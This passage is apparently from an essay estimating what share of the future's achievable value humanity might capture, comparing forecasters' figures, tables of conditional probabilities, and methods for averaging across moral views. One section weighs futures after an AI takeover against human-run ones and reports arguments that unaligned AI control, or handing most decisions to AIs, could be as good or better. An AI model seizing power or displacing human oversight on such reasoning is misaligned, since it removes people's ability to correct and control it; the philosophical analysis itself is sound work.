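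MacAskill's and Taylor's figures are averages over many possible futures, so 5 per cent could mean a one-in-20 chance of a superb future and almost nothing otherwise. Christiano and Greenblatt each judged futures by their own values, so if those values are mistaken, a future they rate highly could still be worth little.

### What the figures rest on

MacAskill gave his lowest estimate in his book *What We Owe the Future*. He later raised it to nearly 10 per cent because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after analysing them in more depth. These arguments are good reasons to reject a figure very close to zero. If there is even a one-in-ten chance that people will aim for the best futures and reach them, the average share captured is already about a tenth. But the arguments give no reason to prefer 5 per cent to 15, so the exact number is a judgement.

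Christiano's figure assumes that bargaining succeeds and that those who care most about the distant future would end up with fairly similar values after reflection. He thought the loss was probably less than a factor of 1,000. He admitted that his impression of other people's values came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

Christiano also suspected, in the same essay, that altruists would create most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of resources, which allows a rough check of his estimate. For that to be true, altruists must do at least 99 times as much good with each unit of resources as other people do. At exactly that ratio, a world captures a tenth of the possible value if altruists control about 9 per cent of its resources, and 2 per cent if they control only 1 per cent. *Should we expect the future to be good* argues that people who care about the distant future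 and share Christiano's values may be too few, compared with fanatics, to have much influence. If so, his estimate could be several times too high even if he was right about how much good altruists do.

Greenblatt stressed that he had very little confidence in his numbers. He guessed that many people would reach values like his after reflection, especially those who care how humanity uses vast amounts of computing power, and he thought small differences in values would not matter much. MacAskill thinks only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. This disagreement probably explains much of the gap between 67 per cent and 5–10 per cent.

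Greenblatt expected careful, altruistic reflection to guide how people use more than half of the computing power in other galaxies. In his view, reflection comes naturally to people, and those who don't reflect probably don't want galaxies. He added that the very rich already spend a reasonable fraction of their money on altruism, and much of the rest on status goods that need not use up many resources. But billionaires give only modestly, and people competing for status could want galaxies too.

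### Multiplying the chances of success

Taylor and MacAskill broke the problem into parts. They considered three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. In each case, they assumed that AI does not take over and that nearly all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, which requires humanity to avoid several kinds of failure. Each probability in the table is conditional on success in the rows above it.

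| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people with power have good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Reflection and bargaining do not go badly wrong | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
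| Value of the future | 21% / 27% / 14% | 4.4% / 6.8% / 4.3% |

Taylor's inputs for 2045 actually multiply to about 16 per cent, but 2035 remains the best date for both. An earlier date leaves institutions less time to prepare and makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a later one makes it more likely that an authoritarian government, such as China's, will lead.

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates differ from each other far more than either's vary by date. Values are "good enough" if they would lead to near-best values after good reflection. MacAskill gives some weight to the possibility that only people who already have some sympathy for utilitarianism have such values. If he accepted Taylor's 65 per cent for 2035 and kept his other inputs, his estimate would rise from 6.8 to 23 per cent. Most of their disagreement is therefore about how strict the standard for "good enough"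 is, and better forecasts of AI progress would not resolve it.

The absolute figures also depend on two simplifications. Taylor and MacAskill assumed that if everything in the table goes well, a near-best future is certain. If it were only 50 per cent likely, every estimate would halve. They also gave no value to futures that fail at any step. If such futures were worth 5 per cent of the best one, MacAskill's figure for 2035 would rise to about 11 per cent.

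They designed the calculation to compare dates, and said that estimating on a different day could easily have changed which date came out best. Taylor called several of her inputs "illegible guesses". Breaking the estimate into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the parts are still guesses. MacAskill's results are close to his earlier range of 5–10 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because he supplied both.

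### Futures run by AI

Human preferences would add little to the value of the future if an AI with its own goals, having taken power against people's wishes, would create a future about as good as a human one. Leaving out trade, Greenblatt guessed that a future run by humanity would have two-thirds of the value of one he controlled, and a future run by such an AI about a ninth. By these guesses, human control is about six times as good as control by the AI.

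Christiano addressed the same comparison in an essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. Many people feel that humanity should be happy for its AI descendants whatever they do. He thought this intuition came from comparing AI systems to children, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, such as an automated PepsiCo that might spread through the universe pursuing some strange version of profit.

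Christiano did not think that every unaligned AI would be worthless. One of his examples was a simulated civilisation that learns about the outside world and works out how to build AI there. A reader objected that anyone willing to hand the universe to this civilisation must expect it to share many human values, which would make it aligned. Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it buys apples when the operator would have preferred oranges, so an AI that is unaligned in his sense could still have excellent values.

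Matthew Barnett argued that, for a total utilitarian, a future run by unaligned AIs might be about as good as one run by humans. Utilitarians care how many beings flourish, whatever their species, so showing that AIs would want different things from people does not show that their future would be worse. A conscious AI might enjoy making paperclips as much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch. Barnett also doubts that consciousness is rare. Octopuses and humans may both be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

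People are not very utilitarian. Few want to create as many happy lives as possible, and many want to leave nature alone even where it could support more happy beings. Barnett expects people to spend most of their new wealth on themselves and their families. AIs trained on human writing would pick up human moral concepts, and might be more utilitarian than people. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences could be good or bad by utilitarian standards, and is plausibly about neutral, but that it is clearly valuable for people alive today and for anyone who wants the human species to survive.

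Greenblatt replied that almost none of the value would come from ordinary consumption. Someone trying to create valuable experiences could get far more of them from the same computing power than a consumer would produce by accident. Selfish people might make their own lives wonderful, but there are only about ten billion of them, and they have no selfish reason to create trillions more people. Since humans and AIs might both be selfish, the comparison between them depends mainly on what the altruists in each group would do. Greenblatt expected thoughtful people to converge substantially on values like his, but thought current training methods would give AIs more peculiar goals.

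Barnett answered that happiness counts the same whether its cause is selfish or altruistic, and asked why humans should be more likely than AIs to reflect or to create good lives. The comparison depends heavily on how much more value deliberate use of resources creates than ordinary consumption. Suppose, for illustration, that people devote 10 per cent of their resources to creating value on purpose and AIs devote 1 per cent. The human future is about nine times as good as the AI future if deliberate use creates 1,000 times as much value per unit of resources, but only 9 per cent better if it creates twice as much.

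Another participant, Rohin Shah, offered a model with a million possible sets of values. If human society gives equal weight to 1,000 of them, including yours, your values get a thousandth of the weight. If an AI's values are a random selection from the million, yours get a millionth on average, so the human future is 1,000 times as good for you.

But Barnett expects AIs to learn much of their morality from people, so their values would not be random. If an AI drew half of its values from the human set, your values would get about one part in 2,000, and the human advantage would shrink from 1,000-fold to twofold. Barnett also pointed out that human values change between generations, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah agreed that such change could be bad, but expected future people to share more of his background than an AI would.

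The comparison also depends on what would happen if nobody from Earth settled space. Greenblatt considered an AI takeover much better than leaving distant galaxies unused forever, but probably somewhat worse than leaving them for aliens. A critic thought the expected value of a universe run by misaligned AI was negative, partly because of the suffering it might contain. Greenblatt guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, an AI that spent 10% of its resources on the best things and 2% on the worst would produce no net value.

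AIs could gain control without seizing power. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, argues in a guest post for Forethought that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think about moral arguments and change their values in response. He expects this to be much better than keeping humans in control. If he is right, human preferences are partly an obstacle to a good future. But people would have to choose these AIs and judge whether their moral reasoning was sound, so the result would still depend on the values people held at the start.

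### Averaging across moral views

Every estimate of the share captured assumes some moral view, so someone who is unsure which view is right may want to average the estimates from several. Moorhouse and MacAskill value common-sense utopia at 0.8 on two views that put a ceiling on value and at 0.0001 on one that doesn't. These values average about 0.53 only if the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views.

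The views also differ about the worst feasible future. It is worth −1 on the view with no limits on value and on the view with both a ceiling and a floor, but −10,000 on the view with a ceiling and no floor. Moorhouse and MacAskill use these figures to compare two options:

| Option | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

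Combining the views requires normalising them, which means deciding how a unit of value on one compares with a unit on another. Variance normalisation adjusts the views so that value varies equally on each, given an estimate of how likely different futures are. It is meant to keep any view from automatically having higher stakes than the others.

Pairwise comparison instead uses what two views agree about. Suffering counts the same on the view with no limits and the view with only a ceiling, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. Good things count the same on the two views with a ceiling, so the best future should be equally good on both. Together, these judgements make the best future 10,000 times as important on the view with no limits as on either of the others.

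The next table shows the results of applying each method to these figures, with dystopia as the worst feasible future. The results are separate calculations, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Variance normalisation requires a probability for each outcome, so both of its rows assume a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 50 per cent chance of common-sense utopia. The two rows assume different chances of the worst future, and the remaining probability goes to extinction.

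| What is equal on all three views | Safe option | Ambitious option | Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 | 0.53 |
| The gap from the worst future to the best | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The spread of values (0.5% chance of the worst) | 0.354 | 0.346 | 0.34 |
| The spread of values (1% chance of the worst) | 0.355 | 0.415 | 0.34 |
| Nothing: pairwise comparison | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

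In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own calculations, the safe option also wins strongly under the first method and narrowly under variance normalisation, while the ambitious option wins under pairwise comparison. With variance normalisation, small changes in the assumed probabilities can change the result. Raising the chance of the worst future from 0.5 to 1 per cent makes the ambitious option win, even though that option carries all the risk of dystopia. This happens because a more likely disaster increases the spread of values on the view that treats it as worst, and the method compensates by scaling down all the values on that view.

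Common-sense utopia captures half of the achievable value under one method of averaging across moral views and 0.03% under another, even though its value on each view stays the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the more plausible methods make the gap between extinction and the best future largest on the view with no limits. That would favour a low estimate for common-sense utopia, but they avoid drawing strong conclusions. An estimate of the share captured should therefore come with the moral view it assumes or the method used to average several views.

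### A worked illustration

An overall estimate can combine the chance that the correct moral view is easygoing, the chance that people converge on the right values, and the share that trade recovers if they do not. Suppose that the future is worth 0.8 if the correct view is easygoing or if people converge. Otherwise, people with the right values get only what they can secure through trade. The expected share is then

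0.8E + (1 − E) × [0.8C + (1 − C)T],

where E is the chance that the view is easygoing, C is the chance of convergence if it is not, and T is the share recovered by trade. The inputs below are invented, except that the range for trade follows Forethought's rough guess for linear views, with between one person in 1,000 and one in 20 holding the right values.

| Input | Low | High | Result if only this input is high |
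|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the view is easygoing (E) | 5% | 50% | 41% |
| Chance of convergence (C) | 1% | 30% | 27% |
| Share recovered by trade (T) | 1% | 50% | 52% |

Humanity captures about 6 per cent of the achievable value if every input is low and about 70 per cent if every input is high. The share recovered by trade affects the result most, including when the calculation starts from the high inputs, where lowering that share alone cuts the result from 70 to 52 per cent. In this example, the share depends on how many people have the right values, which is close to the input Taylor and MacAskill disagreed about most.

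Most of the low estimate comes from the small chance that the correct view is easygoing, which adds 4 percentage points, so a figure near 5 per cent requires hardly any convergence or trade. But the formula averages easygoing and fussy views as if the gap between extinction and the best future were equally important on both views. If the fussy view is unbounded and pairwise comparison gives it almost all the weight, the range becomes about 2 to 59 per cent.

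The formula also leaves out futures worse than extinction. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good, the high estimate would fall to about 53 per cent and the low one to about −5 per cent.
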